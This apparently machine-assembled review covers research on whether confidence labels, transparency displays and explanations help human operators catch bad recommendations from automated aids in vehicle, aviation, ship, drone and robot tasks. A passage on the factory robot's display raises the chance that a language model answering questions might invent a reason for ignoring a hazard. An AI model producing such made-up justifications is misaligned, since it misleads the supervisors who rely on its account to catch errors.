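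The "highly confident" label seems to have changed behaviour more than the "somewhat confident" label. On "somewhat confident" missions, participants accepted and rejected advice at almost the same rates as the group without labels. On "highly confident" missions, their correct rejection rate was nine points lower than that group's. This comparison is rough because it is between different people and each participant saw only ten bad recommendations labelled "highly confident".

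Rejecting a recommendation may take longer than accepting one, whatever the confidence label. The "somewhat confident" missions contained four times as many bad recommendations, so more of the correct decisions were rejections. This could explain the longer decision times on these missions even if participants didn't check more carefully.

### How much the labels could have helped

Participants could have gained little from these labels even by using them perfectly. For an operator with a d′ of 1.8 who always uses the best threshold for the information available, signal detection theory predicts an overall accuracy of 85.4% without labels and 87.2% with them. The labels help because the operator can use one threshold when the advice is 60% likely to be right and another when it is 90% likely. An experiment that compares two separate groups of about 65 people could easily miss a gain this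 small.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, participants leaned towards agreeing by about the right amount when the Recommender was "somewhat confident", but not nearly enough when it was "highly confident". Their threshold on "somewhat confident" missions was −0.23, and the best threshold is about −0.22. On "highly confident" missions, their threshold was −0.53, and the best is about −1.22.

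On "highly confident" missions, operators chose the right vehicle about 88% of the time. If they had accepted the advice without looking at the map, they would have been right on 90% and saved about ten seconds per mission. With high transparency, they were about as accurate as the advice, but with low transparency they were right on only 86% of these missions.

Blindly accepting recommendations could still do more harm than checking them. In each set of 50 "highly confident" missions, blind acceptance would let through all five bad recommendations, whereas participants accepted about two of them but also rejected about four good ones. Ignoring the time spent, checking was therefore worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does at least 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

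### Labels combined with a fuller explanation

Tatasciore and colleagues expected the labels to work better with high transparency. A "somewhat confident" label might prompt operators to study the explanation when an error was most likely, and the fuller display would then help them find the error. High transparency might also protect them from accepting bad advice from the Recommender merely because it had a high-confidence label.

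Neither benefit appeared. High transparency raised the hit rate by six points without labels and by four points with them, so the labels, if anything, slightly reduced the benefit of transparency. Among participants who saw labels, high transparency raised d′ by 0.23 on "somewhat confident" missions and by 0.41 on "highly confident" ones. This is the opposite of what was expected for the "somewhat confident" label, but the difference was not significant.

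Participants correctly rejected wrong "highly confident" advice at a rate of .67 with high transparency, up from .62, but this increase was not significant either. Each display included only five cases of such advice, so one decision changed a participant's rate by 20 percentage points. The results therefore do not rule out that high transparency gives operators useful protection against these errors.

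The labels may also have been less useful with the explanation because the researchers chose at random which good and bad recommendations received each label, in the proportions described above. Participants who looked for the reason behind a "somewhat confident" label, such as a storm whose effect was hard to predict, would not have found one. Labels and explanations might work better together in a real system that expressed low confidence because a sensor had failed and showed the failure in its explanation.

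In another respect, the labels were probably more useful than a real system's would be. A system that has missed a storm, as the Recommender sometimes did, cannot lower its confidence because of that storm. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that confidence information can mislead when a system has missed something or lacks access to it. An explanation could be most valuable in those cases, because an operator can notice that it leaves out the storm.

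### Pilots and icing

Confidence information worked better in an experiment with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. A decision aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence.

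The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls due to icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response failed. Participants in the vehicle task could not have reversed a decision, because the mission ends as soon as they choose a vehicle.

The aid's accuracy also differed much more between high and low confidence than in the vehicle task. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore improve their accuracy by usually rejecting low-confidence advice. Some reported always rejecting it, which meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right. In the vehicle task, always rejecting "somewhat confident" advice would have been wrong on 60% of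 the missions where it was given.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches with no icing aid, with a status display, or with a command display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped them, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display.

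The icing experiments suggest that confidence information helps most when it can reverse the operator's decision. But McGuirl and Sarter's participants were instructor pilots who also had to fly the aircraft, so the difference in reliability may not fully explain why they benefited and the students did not.

### Graded advice

A number on a continuous scale gives operators more information than one of two labels, but people do not necessarily use the extra information. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants to judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The colours were split 52% to 48%, so the task was hard. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its judgment before each image appeared.

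In the first experiment, with 40 adults, the aid also gave a rating, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not by how much. The experimenters generated the ratings in such a way that, if the two colours are equally common, the probability that the aid is right is:

1 / (1 + e^(−3 × rating))

A rating of 2.14 therefore means that the aid is 99.8% likely to be right, and a rating of 0.3 means 71%. The range is much wider than in the vehicle task.

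The second experiment (37 adults) gave only the colour. The third (36 adults) restored the ratings, awarded five points for each correct answer and deducted five for each mistake. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third. The gains in the first two differed by only 0.07 (95% interval −0.27 to 0.41), so there was no sign that the ratings helped.

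Participants could have gained a great deal from them. If a person and an aid make independent judgments, the best possible combination of their evidence has a sensitivity of:

d′ combined = √(d′ operator² + d′ aid²)

Participants had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 without help, and the aid's was 3. Together they could have reached about 3.6, equivalent to about 96% accuracy. In the first experiment, participants with the aid reached about 2.6 and were right on about 90% of images, less often than if they had copied the aid.

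Participants may have ignored the ratings because they did not know what a number like 2.14 meant. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested this by expressing the aid's certainty as a likelihood ratio (such as 39:1), a confidence rating, words, or words with a graphic, among other formats. Performance was similar across formats and far below the best possible level. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest comparing verbal labels with numbers in the vehicle task, but these results give little reason to expect a large difference.

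People seem to make better use of each other's judgments than of an automated aid's, even when the aid states how certain it is. McCarley (2020) reported in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people working with such an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together.

In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants used aids whose reliability differed between groups. They fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance on the aid enough when it was better or when they needed it more. Similarly, the students in the vehicle task continued to reject "highly confident" advice too often.

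### When operators cannot check everything

Confidence information may be more useful to busy operators than to the students in the vehicle task, who had time to check every recommendation. Suppose a supervisor of several vehicles receives 100 recommendations, half "highly confident" and half "somewhat confident", but can check only 50 and has to accept the rest. Without confidence labels, the supervisor would check a random 50 and make about 80 right choices, given the 2024 hit and correct rejection rates. With labels, the supervisor could check the 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations, make about 86 right choices, and accept about 10 bad recommendations instead of about 16.

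Experiments with alarms offer some support for this idea. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and others in which people performed better with graded alarms ("ok", "potentially too high", "too high") than with two-level ones. Participants also had a second task without automated help. However, Bartlett and McCarley cite one of the same studies as failing to find a benefit, so it is unclear how consistent the advantage is.

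Operators who cannot check the advice at all may rely heavily on the system's stated confidence. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. After each image disappeared, an aid usually gave its confidence that the image had contained a target, as 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures matched how often a target was present.

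With clear images, participants reported a target on about 8 of 24 trials when the aid's confidence was 25%, 13 when it was 50% and 18 when it was 75%. The rate at which they reported targets that were not there also rose, from .26 at the lowest confidence to .63 at the highest, compared with .36 without the aid. Spain and Bliss describe this as a form of automation bias, but it may have been partly sensible. When three images in four contain a target, an unsure observer should say "yes" more often, and some of those answers will be false alarms.

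Some participants were told that the aid was an advanced expert system, and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 50% confident, false alarms were significantly more common with the supposed expert (.68 compared with .58). This effect of reputation is harder to defend, because the confidence figures were equally accurate for both aids.

### Uncertainty about the environment

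Information about the environment seems to have helped operators detect bad advice in Mercado's base-defence experiment. According to Bhaskara, the fullest display showed uncertainty by making a vehicle's icon and a wedge of the graphic transparent, and also stated it in writing. Participants rejected more bad advice with this display than with the reasoning alone, and accepted about as much good advice.

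With these statements, participants became better at telling good advice from bad. If the statements had only made them more suspicious, they should also have rejected more good advice, as students in the vehicle task did when the Recommender was less confident. The statements may have helped by directing participants' attention to facts they could compare with the commander's messages. But they may also have worked as a confidence signal if they appeared more often, or seemed more serious, with bad plans.

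The other experiments are less encouraging. In the 2016 version of Stowers's experiment, participants rated the display with uncertainty information the least usable, although Stowers and colleagues did not report whether the difference was significant. That display also contained forecasts and the agent's assumptions, so participants may have disliked the amount of text rather than the uncertainty information. Mercado's participants found the display with uncertainty information about as usable as the one with reasoning alone.

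Bhaskara also reviewed an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which participants monitored a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers. Participants understood and trusted the robot more when a display showed its reasoning and predicted outcomes than when they used simpler displays. These advantages were no longer significant when the display also showed uncertainty, using semi-opaque blocks for possible resource use and larger, fainter areas around hazards whose location was unclear.

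Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. Selkowitz and Stowers were coauthors, so this may not be independent evidence. The result is not necessarily disappointing, since operators who learn that a forecast is uncertain have no particular reason to trust the system more.

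## Choosing the content and form of an explanation

An explanation can help an operator catch a bad recommendation only if it shows the part of the system's work that went wrong. Designers can therefore start with the errors they expect and work out what an operator needs to see to notice each one.

Suppose a ground robot has to carry a medical kit to a casualty in a damaged factory, by either the east corridor or the west ramp. For each route it estimates the travel time and the percentage chance of getting stuck, then calculates:

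score = minutes + 0.5 × percentage chance of getting stuck

A robot recommends whichever of two routes has the lower score. The corridor would take 6 minutes with a 4% chance of getting stuck, so it scores 8. The ramp would take 9 minutes with a 2% chance of getting stuck, so it scores 10. The robot therefore recommends the corridor, and its supervisor has to accept or reject that advice.

Suppose water on the corridor floor actually raises the chance of getting stuck to 20%, and the correct score to 16. If the robot left the water out, a supervisor who had heard about it from a firefighter could notice the omission in a list of the hazards the robot counted. If the robot counted the water but added only one percentage point, the list would look complete, and the supervisor would need to see the size of the adjustment to catch the error.

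The priorities could also be wrong even if the estimates are right. If this is the last medical kit, the supervisor might count each percentage point of risk as two minutes rather than half a minute. The scores would then be 14 for the corridor and 13 for the ramp. The supervisor has to see the weight, or at least the trade-off between time and risk, to notice that the priorities are wrong.

| What the explanation shows | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can leave hidden |
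|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | A missing hazard, or a value that conflicts with what the operator knows | Correct inputs combined wrongly |
| Inputs missed | A relevant fact that the system knowingly left out | Hazards that are absent from its data |
| Weights | Priorities that do not suit the mission | Wrong estimates of time or risk |
| Calculation steps | An adjustment of the wrong size, or faulty arithmetic | Wrong data that go through correct arithmetic |
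| Projected outcome | An implausible or unacceptable result | A wrong result that looks plausible |
| Best alternative | A close contest, or a trade-off the operator would make differently | Errors that affect both options, and options the system never considered |

Missing inputs are the hardest of these to show, because a system cannot list a hazard that is absent from its data. Usually the operator has to infer the gap from the inputs the system did use. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, offer a partial alternative for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Their software finds features that varied widely between demonstrations, such as the robot's distance from a laptop, and uses a fixed sentence to label them as uncertain. People gave more informative demonstrations with this guidance than without it. The method helps people teach a robot rather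 than judge its advice, and it can only name features on a preset list.

### When the data are wrong

An explanation of the calculation cannot show that the system's own data are wrong. If the robot's floor sensor reads "dry" when the floor is wet, the list of inputs will include a dry floor and every later step will be correct. The map will not help if it uses the same sensor. The supervisor needs separate evidence, such as a camera view. The Western Australian vehicle task does not test this kind of error, because its map is always right.

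In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied explanations of decisions made by drones that sometimes misread their surroundings. Seventy-eight crowd workers each watched one roughly 90-second recording of a simulated search by several drones, and seven people with drone experience watched all five recordings. The drones acted without asking for approval, so participants reported what they thought was happening instead of accepting or rejecting advice.

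In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Crowd workers answered 23% of questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% when a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed the object was a person.

Of the crowd workers who saw the false detection, 81% said they had checked the drone's video or wanted to. But the researchers counted ten complaints that objects in the video were hard to recognise. Evidence is of little use to operators if they cannot make it out, however prominently the display presents it.

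Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their study cannot show this because every participant saw some form of explanation. People might have misjudged the same video just as often without an explanation.

Two of the other recordings each showed two drones reporting events at once, with one of the reports being wrong. When the map showed only brief labels beside the drones' icons, 64% of crowd workers understood both events, compared with 48% when detailed boxes also appeared. Each recording had about 16 participants on average, so the difference is two or three people, and the researchers report no statistical test. Median workload was almost the same, at 86 with the brief labels and 84.5 with the detailed boxes.

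The design omitted the detailed box when a drone's confidence was high. This reduces clutter, but it also hides evidence when a drone is wrong despite high confidence. In the recording with brief labels, for example, one drone had high confidence in its report of mist that was not there.

### Why this action rather than another

People who ask why someone did something often want to know why that person did not do something else. A contrastive explanation answers that question by comparing the recommendation with one alternative, which researchers call the foil. For the factory robot, it might be "The corridor is three minutes faster than the ramp."

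The ship navigation system in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* produces such sentences automatically. It scores each possible manoeuvre by adding up seven costs, including collision risk, breaches of the traffic rules and departures from the planned course, and proposes the one with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it selects the cost with the largest value of:

advantage = cost of the foil − cost of the proposed manoeuvre

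It then puts a related measurement, such as the closest distance to another ship, into a sentence template.

This method gives only reasons in favour of the proposal. Suppose the system gives a turn penalties of 12 for collision risk and 18 for leaving the planned course, a total of 30, and gives slowing down penalties of 26 and 8, a total of 34. The explanation would mention that the turn keeps a greater distance from the other ship but not that it requires a longer detour. If the system had overestimated the collision risk of slowing down by only 5, slowing down would be the better choice, but the explanation would not show the officer how close the totals were. The system could use the same penalties to give the strongest reason against the proposal, which would probably be more useful to someone looking for an error.

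Four experienced deck officers tested the system. Each watched four recordings of encounters with one or two other ships, with the option to pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. They then gave six ratings from 0 to 10. They found the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, but were less sure that these gave enough information to make a decision. The sign of added workload comes from a question about their ability to react quickly, not from a workload scale.

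The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four rejections came in one encounter, where the officers wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a traffic rule. The researchers did not score any decision as right or wrong, and every trial included explanations, so we cannot tell from these choices whether the explanations helped. The simulated system also used error-free data on the other ships' positions.

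*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared contrastive explanations with full ones. A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions. In one example, an office robot fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the absence of a colleague who has a coffee machine, and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If someone asks why the robot fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation includes only two of those parts: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own.

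The method removes whatever does not help explain the choice between the two actions. In 1,000 randomly generated plans, contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same length once full explanations exceeded ten parts, even as the full ones kept growing. But because the method leaves out what the two actions have in common, it can hide an error in a belief that both depend on.

In the human experiment, Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, after excluding others who failed attention checks or rated their trust inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full group did, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Neither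 kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

When participants compared the two explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suggests that the choice of foil could partly explain this. One contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. A participant who had wondered about the timing would have learned nothing useful. Three of the four deck officers wanted to choose the foil themselves, and one thought slowing down was a poor default because ships rarely do it to avoid a collision.

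Winikoff's experiment supports contrastive explanations as a shorter form that people may trust more. It does not yet show that they help people catch errors, because it measured opinions rather than decisions to accept or reject advice.

### Facts about the situation

Operators can also judge a recommendation from facts about the situation, without seeing the system's reasons. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared providing such facts with explaining the system's reasons in a simulated Mars landing. The 180 online participants each decided ten times whether to land a probe or abort, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Everyone saw six charts of the proposed trajectory and made an initial decision before receiving the advice.

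Some participants first saw the task context, on screens about navigation satellites, weather and the angle of entry. Others received a local explanation, which gives reasons for one decision rather than describing how the system works in general. It was a single sentence about two or three of the charts, for instance that the heating looked risky. The rest received both or neither. The table shows how often the final decision was correct.

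| | No explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No task context | About 70% | About 80% |
| Task context | About 80% | About 80% |

The weather screen and the explanations each improved accuracy significantly, but having both was no better than having one, perhaps because they exposed the same errors. The AI failed in particular weather conditions, so the weather screen offered a clue to when it was wrong. The explanations also offered a clue, because the researchers wrote those for wrong recommendations to cite charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the advice. A real system might give much more convincing reasons for a bad recommendation.

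With task context, participants also had to judge whether conditions were safe enough for a landing, and then learned the AI's answer to the same question. That answer was always correct, so some of their improvement may be due to the AI's advice rather than the facts on the screens.

The data for the group that had neither kind of help and the group that had only context came from earlier experiments, so the researchers did not assign all 180 people to groups at random. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reported those experiments. When the AI was right 60% of the time, participants who saw the context agreed with its wrong advice significantly less often, but they found the task more mentally demanding.

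Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context guards against overreliance better than explanations do, because people given only the explanation changed their decisions to match the AI slightly more often. This does not by itself show overreliance, since changing a decision to match the AI helps when the AI is right. The reported test also compares all four groups at once, so it does not show that context and explanation differ. Its p value is given as below .0001, but an F value of 3.47 corresponds to a p value of about .02.

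Some participants also had to mark each chart as good, bad or "maybe" before making their initial decision. According to the 2024 paper's table of results, this affected accuracy (p = .014), but according to its text, it did not. In the 2023 experiment with the unreliable AI, people who marked the charts tended to be more accurate but found the work more demanding and frustrating. Asking operators for their own assessment first might therefore be worth testing as a separate measure, whether or not the advice comes with reasons.

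### Explanations that robots generate

Researchers can write an explanation by hand for each recommendation in an experiment, but a robot in the field has to generate its own. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compared explanations that software generated automatically. They note that hand-written explanations can help maintain trust in an imperfect system. Maintaining trust is a different aim from helping people catch errors.

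Wang, Pynadath and colleagues study robots that plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Such a robot assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates the probabilities when it receives sensor readings, and chooses the action with the best expected result. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting behaviour as "often impenetrable to human teammates", even when it is optimal. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill) says that the explanation algorithms of the time did not adequately convey a robot's quantitative reasoning.

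An invented example shows why the choice of numbers matters. Suppose a robot starts with a 10% probability that a room contains toxic gas. Its model assumes that the sensor misses gas 10% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. After a clear reading, the probability of gas falls to:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 1.2%

If damage makes the sensor miss gas half the time, the correct probability is 5.5%, but the robot will still calculate 1.2%. An explanation that includes the assumed miss rate at least lets a supervisor who knows about the damage see why the estimate is too low, whereas the probability alone gives the supervisor no assumption to check.

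### A dashboard or a conversation

Language models can turn such calculations into prose and answer follow-up questions. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a conventional dashboard. They divided 57 people with some experience of AI into three equal groups and asked them to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. An automated detector had given a verdict on each alert, and 14 were right.

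One group saw only the verdict. Another had a dashboard that showed how much each input had contributed, how the verdict would change with different inputs, and general patterns in the detector's behaviour. The third could question a language model, which used the same analyses to answer. Participants made one decision before using their interface and another afterwards.

The first three rows of the table come from the study. The others are calculated from its averages, assuming that participants could only accept or reject each verdict.

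| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .62 | .74 | .71 |
| Agreement with the detector | .74 | .86 | .89 |
| Correct first decisions kept when the detector was wrong | .57 | .29 | .11 |
| Hit rate | .76 | .93 | .93 |
| Correct rejection rate | .30 | .30 | .20 |

On these estimates, the dashboard helped people accept correct verdicts but not reject wrong ones. The conversation helped them accept correct verdicts just as much, but they rejected wrong ones slightly less often than people given no explanation. Accepting every verdict would have given an accuracy of .70, so people with either interface were barely more accurate than the detector, and people with neither were less accurate.

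Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the detector's advice easier to accept without checking. This is plausible, but the evidence that conversation was worse than the dashboard is weak. The researchers used Kruskal–Wallis tests, which can detect a difference somewhere among the three groups, and did not compare the two interfaces directly. With 19 people in each group, the gaps in accuracy (.74 and .71) and in correct decisions kept (.29 and .11) could easily be due to chance.

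Some of the reported test statistics also look too large for 57 people. The statistic for accuracy (9.09) roughly fits the published averages and standard deviations, but the one for agreement is 33.66 when it should be about 9. Perhaps the analysis treated several scores from each participant as independent. A statistic of 9 would still indicate a difference in agreement among the three groups.

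The language model's answer could misrepresent the detector if the analysis misidentifies the inputs that led to the verdict, or if the model summarises the analysis wrongly. To check the analysis, Nguyen and colleagues replace the inputs it ranks as most important with other realistic values and measure how far the detector's probability for its original verdict falls. If the probability drops from .90 to an average of .50, those inputs mattered, but if it stays near .90, the analysis has probably picked the wrong ones.

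They do not report a similar check on the language model's prose. If the analysis identified a burst of network traffic as the main cause but the summary named a position reading, a participant who relied on the summary would check the wrong evidence. The experiment therefore shows how people responded to answers written by a language model, but not whether those answers correctly described how the detector reached its results.

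### Symbols, text, tables and speech

Nguyen's experiment gave people broadly the same evidence in two forms. Most other comparisons, including those in the vehicle task, change the content as well as the form. Bartlett and McCarley varied only the form and found little difference, but they presented the aid's confidence rather than its reasons.

Placing a symbol beside the number it changes should save the operator from searching for the connection, and a table should make it easier to compare two routes on several measures. A sentence can express a condition or an exception that would be hard to draw. These design ideas are reasonable but untested. Speech would leave the operator's eyes free for a video feed, but the operator would have to remember the numbers or ask for them again.

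Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend icons and animations over text, citing general research on visual communication, but they did not test the same explanation in both forms. They also advise limiting explanations to four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported four details on average. Participants reported these details after the researchers stopped the recording, so the average may reflect memory more than how much information an operator can use while looking at the screen.

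### Designing and testing the factory robot's display

The designers of the factory robot should begin by collecting its errors. Suppose it makes 20 bad recommendations in trial runs. In nine it omitted a hazard, in six it relied on a wrong sensor reading, in four it misjudged the size of a hazard's effect, and in one it used a weight that did not suit the mission.

A map could show both routes, with a symbol for every hazard the robot counted and the amount it added for each. A supervisor who knows about the hazards from another source could then spot the 13 omissions and misjudged effects. For the sensor errors, the display needs a recent, legible camera image of each route, with the time it was taken. For the weights, one sentence could state each option's main advantage, such as "The corridor is three minutes faster, but the ramp halves the chance of getting stuck."

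Software can produce that sentence by filling in a template from the robot's calculation, so the designers do not need a language model. If they add one to answer questions, they should use an automatic check to compare every hazard and number in its answers with the calculation. They should also test the model on cases where the robot omitted a hazard, to see whether its answers include a made-up reason for ignoring it.

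The test should compare this display with the ordinary map and a bare recommendation, using the same faults in both conditions. It should include some harmless errors, as the vehicle task does, and give supervisors something else to watch, such as a second robot. The researchers should record how long supervisors take to make wrong decisions as well as right ones.

Studies should score correct rejections separately for each kind of error. If supervisors catch 80% of the omissions and misjudged effects, 50% of the wrong weights and 20% of the sensor errors, their overall correct rejection rate would be about 60%. That figure hides how often they accept recommendations based on a bad sensor, which is four times out of five.

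The designers also need enough faults to detect an improvement. For two separate groups, the approximate number of supervisors needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s² + p(1 − p)/m] / D²

Here p is the typical correct rejection rate, s is the standard deviation of supervisors' underlying rates, m is the number of bad recommendations each supervisor sees, and D is the smallest improvement worth detecting. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If p is .70, s is .15 and D is .10, each group needs about 101 supervisors who see five bad recommendations each, or 52 who see 20. At 90% reliability, 20 bad recommendations require 200 trials per person. Adding faults to shorten the test would make the robot less reliable, which might lead supervisors to check more than they would in the field.

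If supervisors reliably notice missing hazards but still accept routes based on data from a bad sensor, more detail about the calculation will not help. The designers should improve the camera view or add a second sensor, then repeat the test with the same kinds of fault.

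## How far the results apply to trained operators and other systems

Participants in the vehicle task are finished with a vehicle once they choose it, whereas real supervisors stay responsible for their vehicles after the decision, often for several at once. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces*, describe people on shore who monitor and supervise autonomous ships, intervene, and sometimes take direct control. Some decide when to take over, while others stand by for a request from the ship's system. According to the review, unsafe actions by these operators cluster around handovers and emergencies, neither of which occurs in the vehicle task.

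The vehicle task is also short. In the 2024 experiment with confidence labels, participants spent about 11 seconds on each of 200 missions, or less than 40 minutes deciding in total, so the experiment did not test how carefully someone checks advice in the seventh hour of a shift. The worst consequence of a mistake is a smaller bonus. Participants checked more when Loft and colleagues raised that penalty, so stakes probably matter, but a supervisor who could lose a vehicle or a life might behave differently even from those participants.

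Every vehicle mission has one right answer, which follows from rules the participants know, but many real decisions have no single right answer. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) explains that a ship's navigator wants to pass as far as possible from the other ship while changing speed and course as little as possible. Two competent navigators could reasonably disagree about a proposed manoeuvre, which makes it hard even to define a hit rate.

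### Why practice can mislead in either direction

In the second of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display began to help only with practice. In a longer experiment, the benefit might have kept growing, or it might have disappeared as participants became skilled enough to manage without the explanation.

Suppose that the time for a decision falls with practice according to:

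time on mission n = final time + extra time × e^(−n/k)

A larger k means the operator learns more slowly. In this invented example, operators with the minimal display start at 14 seconds and slowly improve towards 8 (k = 300). Those with the full display start at 16 seconds, because they have a graph to learn, and quickly improve towards 9 (k = 50).

| Mission | Minimal display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
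| 25 | 13.5 s | 13.2 s |
| 125 | 12.0 s | 9.6 s |
| 1,000 | 8.2 s | 9.0 s |

An experiment that ended after 50 missions would show almost no difference in time between the two displays, and one that ended after 150 would show a large time saving with the full display. Neither result would indicate that the full display is slightly slower after 1,000 missions, because by then operators with the minimal display recognise at a glance which hazards matter, while those with the full display still have a graph to read.

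Practice could raise or lower accuracy. Real systems often fail under particular conditions, such as when rain impairs a sensor, and an experienced operator may learn the pattern without any explanation. But that operator may have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row and stopped checking them. Students in the vehicle task see many errors in a short time and learn the right answer after each mission, so they have more reason to keep checking and a better chance to learn how.

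### What experience changes

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) shows how novices differ from people who know the system, though it did not test explanations. In the experiment, 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of AI or robotics, and five had substantial experience. The robot ran into trouble in each tunnel, such as getting stuck against an obstacle, and participants could help it once by placing a point on the map for it to drive to.

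Novices intervened earliest. More experienced participants waited longer because they knew the robot sometimes freed itself. The researchers then continued each simulation, and the robot covered significantly more ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone, but not after help from novices.

Novices nevertheless rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, similar to the experienced group's 6.8 and higher than the intermediate group's 4.2. If novices overestimate their ability, explanations given only on request may not reach the operators who most need them. However, the ratings come from only 19 participants.

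The differences in behaviour are also less certain than the published p values suggest. The comparison of expertise levels appears, from the degrees of freedom, to have treated 108 interventions as independent, although they came from 27 people, only five of them experienced.

In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. Late in the mission it turned into a long passage it had already explored, and few participants noticed, so experience did not keep them from missing a mistake that involved no visible difficulty. Explaining the robot's choice of route might have exposed the mistake.

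Much of the expertise that Jiang and colleagues observed is knowing when the system will recover and when it will fail. Explanations are meant to provide some of that knowledge, so they might help novices most. A message such as "trying another way round, 15 seconds" could stop a novice from interfering too soon, while an expert would have waited anyway. But experts may get more from a detailed explanation because they can tell which part of it is wrong. Researchers would have to give both groups the same explanations to find out which group benefits more.

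### Aviators with four tasks at once

The most prominent warning about explanations for trained operators comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In each of four ten-minute sessions, the aviators used one screen to respond to warning lights, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, keep a drifting circle on a target and pump fuel between tanks.

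Software could take over any of these tasks, and performed them about as well as a novice or slightly better. It used a model to estimate the aviator's workload from their current tasks. When the estimate rose above a threshold, the software either suggested automating a task, by turning a switch red, or took the task over without the aviator's approval. The opaque display had only the switches, while the transparent display also had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, with controls to adjust how the software made its decisions.

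Vogl and colleagues report that the panel significantly increased workload (p = .002), although they had expected it to reduce workload. They recommend opaque displays for demanding phases of flight, with explanations mainly in training or on request. The vehicle task gives little support for offering explanations on request, since Tatasciore and colleagues found that letting students choose the display did not make them more accurate.

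The workload score that increased combined ten measures, including heart activity, pupil size and task performance. The aviators' own ratings hardly changed. This table averages the published results across sessions with and without forced takeovers.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, NASA scale (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload, rated during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
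| Multitasking efficiency | .63 | .80 |
| Warning-light score (0 to 100) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | .78 | .70 |
| Predicting what would happen next (0 to 1) | .29 | .63 |

According to the report's text, the panel made aviators worse at multitasking, monitoring the lights and predicting what would happen, but the published averages show the opposite on all three. Only the result for understanding agrees with the text. The researchers had reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which may have led to an error in either the table or the interpretation.

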